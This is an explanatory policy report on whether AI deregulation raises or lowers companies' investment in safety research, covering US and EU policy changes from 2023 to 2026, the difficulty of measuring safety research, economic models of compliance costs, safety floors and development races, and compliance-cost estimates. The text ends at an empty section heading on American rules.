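# Does AI Deregulation Raise or Lower Investment in Safety Research? The Evidence

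## The competing claims, the policies and what counts as safety research investment

AI deregulation is government action that repeals, delays, weakens or blocks binding duties on the companies that develop artificial intelligence. AI safety research is work that produces new knowledge about preventing harm from AI systems. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer) and the science of testing models for dangerous capabilities. Universities and governments do some of this research, but much of it happens inside the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because their staff have the fullest access to those models and the computing power to experiment on them.

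People disagree about whether deregulation raises or lowers AI companies' spending on safety research. The freed-resources claim is that removing rules frees money, staff time and computing power, which companies then put into safety research. The weakened-incentives claim is that companies do less safety research once rules no longer require or reward it. The question became practical in January 2025, when President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI. No known study isolates the causal effect in either direction, so the evidence is indirect.

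### Who makes each claim

The most prominent advocate of lighter rules is the White House. The administration wrote in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that the private sector "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" (text hosted by the Emerging Technology Observatory, 2025, *2025 AI Action Plan*). In his June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump attributed the growth of AI investment to "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers and researchers. Europeans have made similar arguments. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and a co-founder of the AI company Mistral, warned in 2023 that high compliance costs under the EU's AI Act "could kill Mistral" (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*).

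These statements all concern growth, investment or the survival of firms, and none mentions safety research as a use for the savings. They support the freed-resources claim only if rules use up something safety researchers are short of, repeal gives it back, and the company then spends it on safety research rather than on its next model. The Action Plan does not rely on that last assumption. It says that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are poorly understood and calls for breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness, but it proposes a government programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency to achieve them.

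The clearest statement of the weakened-incentives claim comes from Anthropic (2025), a developer. It endorsed SB 53, a California bill on transparency for large AI developers, arguing that without it companies could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Anthropic had a stake in the bill because, by its own account, it already followed the practices the bill would require. The law would therefore require little change from Anthropic while binding any rival that did less. Anthropic's claim is also broader than research, since it covers disclosure.

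David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said in October 2026 that the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pact, was "no substitute for hard law" (ABC News, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, 2026). He worried about letting the leading companies police themselves when new models arrive every few weeks.

This claim also has a weakness. Repealing a rule removes an incentive only if the rule supplied one, and companies have other reasons to do safety research. *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considered three incentives: reputation, regulatory burden, and whether the research makes the company's own products more useful. A technique that makes a chatbot follow instructions better will attract funding under almost any legal regime. The study also identified three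 areas where companies had published few or no papers and incentives were unlikely to strengthen: safety by design, safety among many interacting AI systems, and "model organisms" of misalignment, which are models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour. Deregulation cannot do much to reduce company research in those areas if regulation was never likely to encourage it.

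The two claims are compatible. In the same year, a company could save staff time on reports and face less pressure to fund research, and the net result would depend on which effect was larger.

### Racing and public money

Policy can also change the pace of competition. A company might spend another three months testing a model if its rivals had to do the same, but skip the work if they did not. In that case, deregulation would reduce safety research even if the company's managers cared about it as much as before. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies. One of its reviewers, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, judged in July 2026 that the race for capabilities had become more extreme and that companies had backed away from earlier commitments to match their safety measures to what their models can do.

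Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, applies the same reasoning to states. Each government cuts rules for fear of falling behind, its rival does the same, and neither keeps any lead it gains, because AI capabilities spread quickly. Abiri, a law professor, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He also disputes the premise of the freed-resources claim, arguing that well-designed rules often speed up innovation, in which case repealing them would free very few resources. His evidence for this is thinner because, as he acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules.

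A government that cuts rules may also raise or lower its own spending on safety research at the same time, so total investment can change for reasons unrelated to companies' duties. The Action Plan listed interpretability, control and robustness as priorities for federal research and called for new facilities for testing AI systems, but it did not set budgets for this work. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observed a similar gap in the June 2026 order, which gave agencies new tasks but relied on existing appropriations.

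### The policy changes, 2023 to 2026

**October 2023.** President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its main duties on companies are in section 4.2 of the text in the Federal Register (2023). Biden instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", meaning roughly a general-purpose model whose abilities could pose a serious risk to national security or public health. The company had to tell the government about three things:

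- its current and planned training of such models;
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make the model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

Until the department set other conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. Biden told the department to propose regulations requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who train large models.

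Section 4.2 did not require companies to do safety research. Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of whatever relevant tests they had run. Commentators with different sympathies read the order similarly. Air Street Press, an investment firm's publication, predicted in November 2024 that Republicans would find "not all that much to dismantle" at the federal level, because the requirements were mostly about notification and applied to only a few labs. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique from the left, counts only two principal categories of regulation in the order, one for AI companies and one for cloud companies.

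Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Loesel (2026), writing in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* for a think tank that favours the hands-off approach, says the reasoning was that a duty to share safety test results threatened to slow innovation and hand the lead in AI to China.

The revocation therefore removed few binding duties. Companies no longer had to prepare some reports, but little of what was revoked had required them to do research. Both claims predict a small direct effect, so a large change in safety research after January 2025 would need a further explanation. One possible explanation is that companies' expectations changed. The administration wrote in the Action Plan that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", and a company that had been preparing for such a regime could now stop.

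The White House released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan asked federal agencies to find and revise rules that hinder AI, to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funds, and to review Federal Trade Commission investigations that might advance burdensome theories of liability (the duty to pay damages after harm). The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte (2025), in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, described the plan's goals as nonbinding. The Reason Foundation, in *A look at the White House's pro-innovation artificial intelligence 'action plan'*, judged that it mostly consolidated orders Trump had already issued. The plan's release is therefore a weak dividing line for before-and-after comparisons.

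In December 2025, Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state regulation of AI, arguing that a patchwork of state rules could stifle the industry. When a federal law or action overrides state laws on the same subject, it is called preemption. A president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, so the order's immediate effect on companies' duties was smaller than intended.

Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are covered. The order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service interpreted the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety (building human values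 into systems) towards AI security (protecting systems from attack).

In July 2026, the European Union's Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act and postponed its duties for high-risk systems, which are those in sensitive uses such as hiring. Most of these duties had been due to apply from August 2026. The Act's obligations for general-purpose models, which the EU code of practice spells out, are a separate part of the law and matter more to the developers of the largest models.

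### The export-control action of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order that disclaimed licensing, Anthropic received a letter directing it to suspend access to two leading models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) called the directive unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

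According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said the technique had exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the department lifted the controls at the end of June and that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

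OpenAI faced similar pressure. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and it got clearance for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name. The Foundation for American Innovation agrees, and its paper *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order of 2 June had created an involuntary approval regime from the start.

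Labeling everything after January 2025 "deregulated" would therefore misdescribe the summer of 2026, when the government was deciding when two leading companies could release their newest models. The effect of that intervention on research is hard to predict. It gave companies a strong commercial reason to work on jailbreak resistance, but such an incentive works best when a company can tell what would satisfy the regulator, and the letter Anthropic received gave no details. Axios, in *AI+ Government*, described the administration's approach as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

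### Research, compliance and product safety

Companies use the word "safety" for several kinds of work, and deregulation may not affect them equally. A team that invents a method for detecting when a model conceals its reasoning is doing safety research, because it produces new knowledge. If the same team runs established tests on a new model and reports the results to a government office, it is doing compliance work. Engineers who tune a filter so that a chatbot refuses to write malware are making a product safer, but they may learn nothing that applies to other systems.

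These categories overlap in practice. Anthropic stated in June 2026 that government bodies, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and that it kept customers' data for 30 days in part to research jailbreaks. Some of that effort probably yielded general knowledge, and much of it served one product. The distinction matters for both claims. If a repeal let a company close its reporting office, its "safety" headcount would fall while its research stayed the same. A new law that made it hire twenty people to write reports would raise the headcount, though research might even decline.

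Even among published papers, what counts as safety research is a matter of judgment, so a company can rank high on one list and barely appear on another. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group that tracks AI publications, explains in *How we define AI safety* that it probably would not count an article on making AI systems more accurate in general, but probably would count one on methods for keeping a system to a particular set of values. Its tally in *AI safety* lists 86 safety articles from Microsoft from 2019 to 2024, the same number as from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Future of Life Institute uses a narrower definition, research relevant to extreme risks, which includes interpretability, the oversight of systems more capable than their overseers, and testing for dangerous capabilities.

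### What the available measures miss

Outsiders have four ways to estimate how much safety research a company does.

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Findings that anyone can read and count | Unpublished work, the quality and cost of each paper, and the months between doing the work and publishing it |
| Staff | How many people a company assigns to safety | People who split their time, job titles that differ between companies, and whether the work is research or compliance |
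| Computing power | Whether safety teams can run experiments on large models | Most of the picture, because companies seldom disclose how they divide it; a promised allocation may also differ from the real one |
| Money | The total cost, in principle | The safety portion of company accounts, and whether higher spending bought more research or only dearer salaries |

Each measure can be expressed as an amount or as a safety share, meaning safety research as a fraction of the company's papers, staff, computing power or spending. The two can move in opposite directions. A company that doubles its safety staff while tripling its workforce has more safety researchers but a smaller safety share of staff. Supporters of the freed-resources claim could correctly cite the increase in safety researchers, while supporters of the weakened-incentives claim could correctly cite the fall in safety share.

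For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. They used public evidence up to 3 June and a company survey, which five of the nine completed, according to Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Only two of the indicators directly concern safety research, one covering the work a company publishes and one its support of outside researchers, so an overall grade reflects a company's general conduct far more than its investment in research.

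The Index also shows how counting papers over time can mislead. Its list of company research comes from AILabWatch, an independent tracker whose last major update was on 15 September 2025. The institute's staff added later papers, along with papers from companies the tracker had not covered, so a rise or fall around that date could reflect the change of compiler.

### Why a before-and-after difference is not enough

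Suppose a company published 40 safety papers in the year before a deregulatory policy and 60 in the year after. The extra 20 might be the policy's doing, but the company may also have grown, or the field may have become more fashionable. To separate these explanations, researchers need a comparison group: companies or places that the policy did not affect, which indicate what would have happened without it. If similar companies outside the policy's reach went from 40 papers to 70 over the same period, the estimate becomes:

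(60 − 40) − (70 − 40) = −10

In this invented example, the apparent gain of 20 papers becomes a loss of 10. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the policy change. Data from earlier years can make this assumption plausible, but researchers can never observe directly what would have happened.

Good comparison groups are scarce for AI because a federal order takes effect for all the leading American developers on the same day. It is also hard to compare companies just above the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations with those just below it, because very few companies trained models near that size, and those that did were also among the richest.

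Foreign companies are a poor substitute, because their own governments were changing course in the same years. Kraus dates France's turn against binding rules for general-purpose models to late 2023, more than a year before Trump's second term, and notes that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in the first half of 2025. Foreign developers also compete with American ones, so a policy that speeds up the race in the United States may change what they do too.

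Timing also makes the effect of the revocation hard to measure. Companies could expect it after the November 2024 election, so some may have adjusted before the date a before-and-after study would use. Papers published in the spring of 2025 often described work begun under the old order. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had breakthrough hacking abilities, which gave every developer a reason to spend more on safety regardless of what the law required.

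## What economic models predict when safety rules are removed

Economic models show what must be true for the freed-resources claim or the weakened-incentives claim to hold, though they cannot supply the comparison groups that AI lacks. They also show that a rule can raise spending on safety while making the product less safe, a possibility that neither claim allows for.

### Why cancelling a fixed cost may change nothing

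The simplest model has one company, which spends on safety research until the last dollar returns exactly a dollar. The return may come as fewer accidents, more customers or fewer lawsuits. Suppose that spending s million dollars brings in 20√s million, and that the company also pays F million a year for reports that a rule requires, however much research it does. Its gain is:

20√s − s − F

When a company spends s million dollars on research, one more dollar of research returns 10/√s dollars. That return falls to one dollar when s is 100, so the company spends $100 million. The fixed cost of compliance, F, does not affect this amount. If the government cancels a reporting duty that cost $5 million, the company saves $5 million but still spends $100 million on research, because the next million would return slightly less than a million.

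The result differs if the rule rewarded the research. A regulator might approve a product faster when the company can explain how its model works, or a court might award smaller damages against it. Suppose such rewards made up a fifth of the return, so that repeal cuts the return from 20√s to 16√s. In this invented case, the company reduces its research spending from $100 million to $64 million, and the money it saves on reports does not reverse any of that cut.

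The freed-resources claim applies only to a company that is short of cash, staff or computing power and therefore stops investing while another dollar would still return more than a dollar. Suppose a company has 100 skilled researchers, cannot hire more, and assigns five of them to compliance reports. Capability research, which makes models more powerful, returns three times as much as safety research at the same staffing. With square-root returns like those above, the company does best with nine researchers on capabilities for every one on safety. When repeal frees the five, four and a half go to capability research and half of one goes to safety research. If the five were safety specialists with little to offer a capabilities team, nearly all of them might move to safety research.

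Some compliance costs are not fixed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) compares two ways of charging a business for access to a language model. A fee per token (a small chunk of text) raises the cost of each use, so the business produces less, while a flat subscription does not change its output. The same logic applies to compliance costs. Removing a charge on each model release should lead to more releases, and so to more of any safety testing a company does for each release. Removing a flat annual charge should not, unless the charge was large enough to close the company, as Cédric O feared for Mistral. In that case, repeal would preserve whatever safety research the company did.

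### Where extra computing power could come from

The freed-resources claim looks most plausible for computing power, which is scarce. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) draws on Anthropic's registration statement for its stock-market listing. In it, the company wrote that demand for computing power had historically exceeded what it had available. Anthropic also described its computing power as a single pool that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use, so a chip released from one task can move to another.

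Safety research may get little of the computing power freed by removing safety rules. Anthropic estimated, using best-effort labels, that safety took about 6 percent of its research computing power in one week of 2026. Safety would get the same share of newly freed research capacity if the company divided it in the same proportion, but the company could divide it differently. Removing a rule that only requires written reports would also free very few chips, because writing reports uses so few.

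Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers two much larger sources, the computing power that serves customers and the computing power used for capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their services now but doesn't change when each new model arrives. Taking it from capability research delays better models, which also hurts customers, but gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives. In his baseline, taking it from capability research causes the smaller loss once that research uses more than about 64 percent of a company's computing power.

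According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. This suggests that capability research is the cheaper source, though the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, and the equivalent figure for 2025 was 62 percent. The threshold also depends heavily on how much customers are assumed to value the service. In Gan's model, a regulator chooses the allocation and the company has no aims of its own, so the result concerns what would be cheapest for society and does not predict that an unregulated company would make the same choice.

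### A developer, a specialist and a minimum standard

AI products often pass through two companies, and a rule on one can change what the other does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse a game between a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example into a medical chatbot. In the simplest version, customers care only about safety. The developer brings the model to safety level β₀, and the specialist then raises it to β₁. Customers pay r for each unit of final safety. The developer receives a share δ of that revenue and the specialist receives the rest:

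Developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The squared terms mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. A regulator can set a minimum safety level, or floor, for either company or both. If a company expects a loss, it can withdraw, and then there is no product.

If each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, the companies split that revenue equally in a fixed ratio, and the cost coefficients are 1, then each company earns 2 for every unit of final safety. Each adds 1 unit, because at that point the cost of the next small improvement reaches 2 per unit. Final safety is 2, the total cost is 2, and each company makes a profit of 3.

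Now the regulator requires the specialist, and only the specialist, to reach 1.6, which is below the level the two companies were already achieving. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 1.6 whatever the developer does. If the developer adds 1 as before, it still makes 3. If it adds nothing, the specialist must supply the full 1.6, and the developer collects half of 6.4, or 3.2, at no cost, so it stops investing. The specialist pays 1.6², or 2.56, and keeps a profit of 0.64. Final safety has fallen from 2 to 1.6, while total spending has risen from 2 to 2.56. Laufer and colleagues use the term "backfiring" for a safety rule that leaves the final product less safe than it would be with no rule.

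A floor of 2.5 has the opposite effect on safety. The specialist would lose money if it had to reach 2.5 alone, so the developer adds 0.26, just enough for the specialist to break even. The same formulas give the other cases in the table.

| Floor | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Total cost | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
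| 1 on the specialist | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.6 on the specialist | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.56 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 2.5 on the specialist | 0.26 | 2.24 | 2.5 | 5.07 | 4.93 | 0 |
| 1.5 on the developer | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 2.75 | 4 |
| 2 on the developer, 4 on the specialist | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Repeal reverses each row. Removing the floor of 1 changes nothing, removing the floor of 1.6 raises safety from 1.6 to 2 and cuts spending, and removing the floor of 2.5 lowers both safety and spending. A researcher who saw only that spending fell after a repeal could not tell whether the product had become safer. Spending is also a poor guide to the level of safety, because the two rules that produce a final level of 2.5 cost different amounts, 5.07 and 3.25.

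With minimum safety requirements on both companies, safety doubles and both make more money than with no rule. They could not reach that outcome by agreement, because once the developer had done its part, the specialist would gain by doing less than it promised. Laufer and colleagues call such a rule a commitment device and suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation. Repealing it would lower safety, spending and profits.

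The calculation above fixes the split at one half for simplicity, but in the paper the two companies bargain over the split after the regulator announces the floors. Bargaining can keep some floors from backfiring. If the companies choose the split that maximizes their joint profit, then under the floor of 1.6 they would give the developer just under 40 percent of the revenue. A developer with that share invests only about 0.8, so it saves too little by stopping, and final safety stays at 2. With these numbers, only floors between about 1.76 and 2 would still backfire.

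Laufer and colleagues prove that a floor can still backfire under this kind of bargaining. In their example, the unregulated level is 0.5, the floor is 0.49, and safety falls by at most 2 percent. They also prove that for any fixed revenue split that gives both companies a share, some floor just below the unregulated level will backfire. When they solved 49,686 games in which the companies chose performance as well as safety, they found backfiring under all three bargaining rules they tried. It occurred when the floor was slightly below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist. Backfiring is therefore common in this model, but its size depends heavily on how the companies share revenue.

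The model covers any effort that makes a product safer. Which company makes that effort matters for safety research, because developers are better placed to do research, while a specialist required to meet a minimum level of safety is more likely to buy filters and run established tests. A weak rule on specialists could therefore reduce safety research by more than it reduces the safety of the final product. Executive Order 14110 is a poor example of such a rule because it set no minimum level of safety.

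### Why Tsoy finds no backfiring

Tsoy, a researcher at the INSAIT institute in Sofia, reaches a different result in his October 2026 paper. He models one provider of a language model and several competing businesses that use it, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot lowers their costs but sometimes causes accidents, for instance by giving a customer bad legal advice. Safety training makes accidents rarer. The provider trains first. Each business then negotiates a fee with the provider and does its own additional training before competing for customers.

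Each business has a target for total safety training and adds whatever the provider's work leaves undone. If the target is 100 units and the provider's work is worth 30, the business adds 70. A floor of 80 on the businesses changes nothing, because they already exceed it. A floor of 120 forces them to add more, and Tsoy proves that the provider does at least as much as before. A floor on the provider does not reduce the total either. In this economic model, repealing a floor can therefore leave safety training unchanged or reduce it. Repeal can increase safety training only if the floor was so strict that it had kept companies out of the market. Tsoy notes that a very strict rule could lead the provider to leave or businesses to decide against using its AI model.

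Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier paper's quadratic costs and its lack of a direct model of downstream competition and bargaining. This is a little unfair, since Laufer and colleagues do let the companies bargain. The timing of the bargaining is a more important difference. In the earlier game, the companies agree on the split before anyone invests, so the developer earns nothing extra for saving the specialist money. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the fee after the provider has finished training, so a provider that has saved its customers work can charge them more.

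If only that assumption changes, the rule no longer backfires in the worked example. Suppose the developer does its work first, and the two companies then agree on a flat fee that splits the remaining gain equally. With no rule, the developer still adds 1, but the specialist now keeps the full 4 for each extra unit and adds 2, for a final level of 3. A floor of 1.6 has no effect. A floor of 3.5 leads the developer to add about 1.17 instead of 1, because its work now spares the specialist some very expensive improvements. This version still assumes quadratic costs and a specialist with no competitors. Backfiring is therefore most likely where companies fix their revenue shares in advance, and less likely where the developer sells access to a finished model at a negotiated price.

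Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little even when safety rules do not backfire. Its safety training benefits every business it supplies, but it negotiates with each one separately and captures only part of the value. As a group, the businesses would pay for more training, but no single negotiation produces that payment. Competition leads the businesses themselves to invest more than would be best for the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot lowers a business's costs and wins customers from its rivals. A moderate safety floor for the provider can therefore raise industry profit as well as safety, and repealing it would lower both.

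Tsoy also considers fines for accidents. Larger fines make each accident more expensive, so the companies do more safety training. By the same reasoning, reducing fines or liability would lead them to do less. Economists have tested this prediction in other industries.

These results depend on accidents being costly to the businesses that cause them. Tsoy analyzes only lower-impact errors that become predictably rarer as companies collect more training data, and he explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency loses customers when its chatbot misleads them, but a developer whose model helped someone make a biological weapon would bear only a small part of the harm, so market pressure alone would give it far less reason to prevent that harm. Tsoy's reassuring result therefore applies least to research on extreme risks, the kind that most concerns many supporters of regulation.

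### Racing to build the first powerful system

While the companies in these supply chains gain from each other's safety work, rival developers may gain by cutting their own. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

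A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium follows from one comparison. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth se. Against that, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The team stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

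se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

When μ and e (enmity) both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 percent. If the enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, both take full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues do not include a regulator in their model, but a minimum safety level for all teams is easy to add. If two such teams must both keep safety at 0.8, the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 20 percent and each team is as likely to win as before, so both are better off. In its most serious form, the weakened-incentives claim is that repealing this minimum would return safety to 0.5. Adding or repealing a minimum of 0.3 would change nothing, because the teams already choose 0.5 without one.

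The model can also represent the resources that repeal frees. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets a team's capability as how quickly it could build the system given its talent, money and other resources. If repeal gives every team the same extra resources, their relative positions stay the same and so does their safety. If it helps some teams more than others, the effect on safety depends on which teams gain more. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e. If e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, for example, it chooses a safety level of 0.3. If a fixed compliance cost had weighed more heavily on the smaller second team, the resources freed by repeal might narrow the gap to 0.2, and the leader would cut its safety level to 0.2.

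Public knowledge of capabilities also raises the chance of disaster in this model. With two teams and μ and e equal to 1, the chance is 50 percent when nobody knows any capabilities and 67 percent when everyone knows them all. This is an argument only against disclosure rules that reveal to rivals how capable a company's systems are, while the reports under Executive Order 14110 went to the government. Disclosing safety practices could also build trust, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend as a way to reduce enmity.

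The race model simplifies by assuming that safety work slows a team down but costs no money, that there is one winner, and that no team can do research that makes its system both safer and more capable. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents a later race model in which safe development is slower and also costs money, and a team that ignores precautions risks a setback of its own. In this model, cheaper safety work would make the safe choice more attractive, but repealing a reporting duty makes safety work cheaper only if the reports were part of its cost.

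Some of the predicted behaviour also appears in people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants raced against an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to what the opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Armstrong and colleagues derive a similar pattern for teams that know only their own capability, with weaker teams choosing less safety. Unlike companies, the participants did not answer to boards, customers or courts, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect among companies than for its size.

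*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among present-day AI developers. In the baseline, three companies each devote 50 percent of their computing power to capability research and 5 percent to safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan takes that chance from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses it as an input to the model. If a rule raised every company's safety share to 25 percent, the companies would race harder, raising their capability share to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent. It would fall to 4 percent if their pace were also coordinated.

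Repealing such a rule would therefore raise the danger, but by less than the loss of safety research alone would, because the companies would also slow down a little. Gan fixes the safety share in advance, so he cannot predict how much safety research companies would choose to do without the rule. His 25 percent case also leaves no computing power for customers, which no company would accept for long. The result is most useful as a warning that rules on safety spending and rules on speed have different effects.

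### Predictions that evidence could check

If the fixed-cost argument is right, ending a reporting requirement should not change safety research at companies that can easily raise money and hire. Any increase should appear at companies that were short of the staff or chips that compliance had used, and capability research at those companies should usually grow too. If safety research increased only at the richest developers, the fixed-cost argument would not explain it.

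Repealing a safety rule should reduce safety work mainly at companies that were doing the legal minimum. Companies that already did more have no reason to change, unless they were relying on the rule to restrain their rivals. Anthropic says it followed the practices in SB 53 before California required them, so its behaviour after a repeal would test only whether it had relied on the law in that way. A company that changed its practices to comply would be a better test of the rule's direct effect.

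A safety rule can backfire only if it falls mainly on the businesses that adapt models. The European Union's July 2026 decision to postpone its duties for high-risk systems is a possible test, although many developers of general-purpose models kept their duties. If Laufer and colleagues are right and the postponed standards were weak, developers should do more safety work while the businesses that adapt their models spend less on it. Tsoy's model predicts no change if the standards were weak, and less safety training by those businesses if the standards were strict. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to measure how safe the finished products are as well as how much each side spent.

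The race models predict that after the repeal of a rule that applies to every company, companies will spend less time testing each AI model before release, and those that have fallen behind will cut the most. The leader should cut its testing when its lead shrinks. If testing times fell equally at every company, regardless of its position or how close its rivals were, a general loss of interest in safety would be a more convincing explanation than racing.

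## How much money and staff time rules cost AI companies

Repealing a rule can free no more money and staff time for safety research than companies were spending to comply with it. For developers of the most capable models, published estimates of compliance costs range from about 300 hours of staff time a year for a single reporting requirement to about €1.4 million per model for a broad set of tests and documents. Nobody has published audited figures, and most of the estimates come from people who wanted the rules to be stricter or looser.

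### Estimates for the EU AI Act

The best-known official estimate comes from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, which put the cost of the duties on high-risk systems at €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. The Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats those figures. They are maximum totals for all providers of high-risk systems together and do not cover the separate duties on general-purpose models, so they have little to do with the developers of those models.

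The closest estimate for those duties comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). This non-profit interviewed experts at AI companies and testing organisations, then priced the European Parliament's draft rules, the strictest version under negotiation at the time. For a model trained with 10²⁶ computing operations, it estimated:

- €644,000 for extra testing by the company's own staff;
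- €410,000 for outside evaluators;
- €360,000 for technical documents and a quality management system.

Compliance would cost about €1.4 million in total, or 0.07 percent of the nearly €2 billion the non-profit estimated such a model would cost to build. For a model trained with a hundredth of the computing power, compliance would cost about €820,000, or 1.34 percent of the cost of building it.

These figures depend on assumptions about staffing, such as five extra people working full time for three months on the smaller model. The Future Society assumed high salaries and a failed first outside evaluation, which should raise the estimate. But it also wanted stricter rules, which gave it a reason to show that they would be cheap. It estimated the costs of a draft that the final Act replaced.

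Academic papers often quote much higher numbers. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) both cite earlier estimates that the Act could add up to 17 percent to the cost of an AI system, and that complying could cost up to €400,000 for some systems. A €400,000 bill is 17 percent of the cost of a system worth about €2.4 million. The percentage cannot sensibly be applied to a €2 billion model, where it would come to about €340 million, enough to employ 800 researchers for a year at the highest salary in The Future Society's calculation.

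*Red Teaming AI Policy* adds that high costs give companies a reason to avoid the rules. A company that avoids a rule doesn't pay to comply with it, so repealing the rule would save that company less than the estimates imply.

When the European Commission proposed the AI part of the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, it also estimated that cutting the rules would save €297 million to €433 million a year. More than half, €223 million, came from dropping the requirement that companies using AI make sure their staff understand it. The Commission assumed a saving of €1,000 for each of 222,750 companies. Nearly all the rest, €68 million to €204 million, came from delaying the high-risk duties until technical standards were ready. The Commission assumed that complying without standards would cost 34 percent more, based on the average from a survey in which about 40 percent of respondents gave no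 figure. The average comes to 34 percent if those respondents are counted as expecting no increase.

None of the savings comes from the duties on general-purpose models. The larger figure in the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) is up to €5 billion by 2029, which covers the whole package, including changes to data protection and cookie rules. Companies that do alignment or interpretability research would receive very little of either sum.

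### Estimates for American rules

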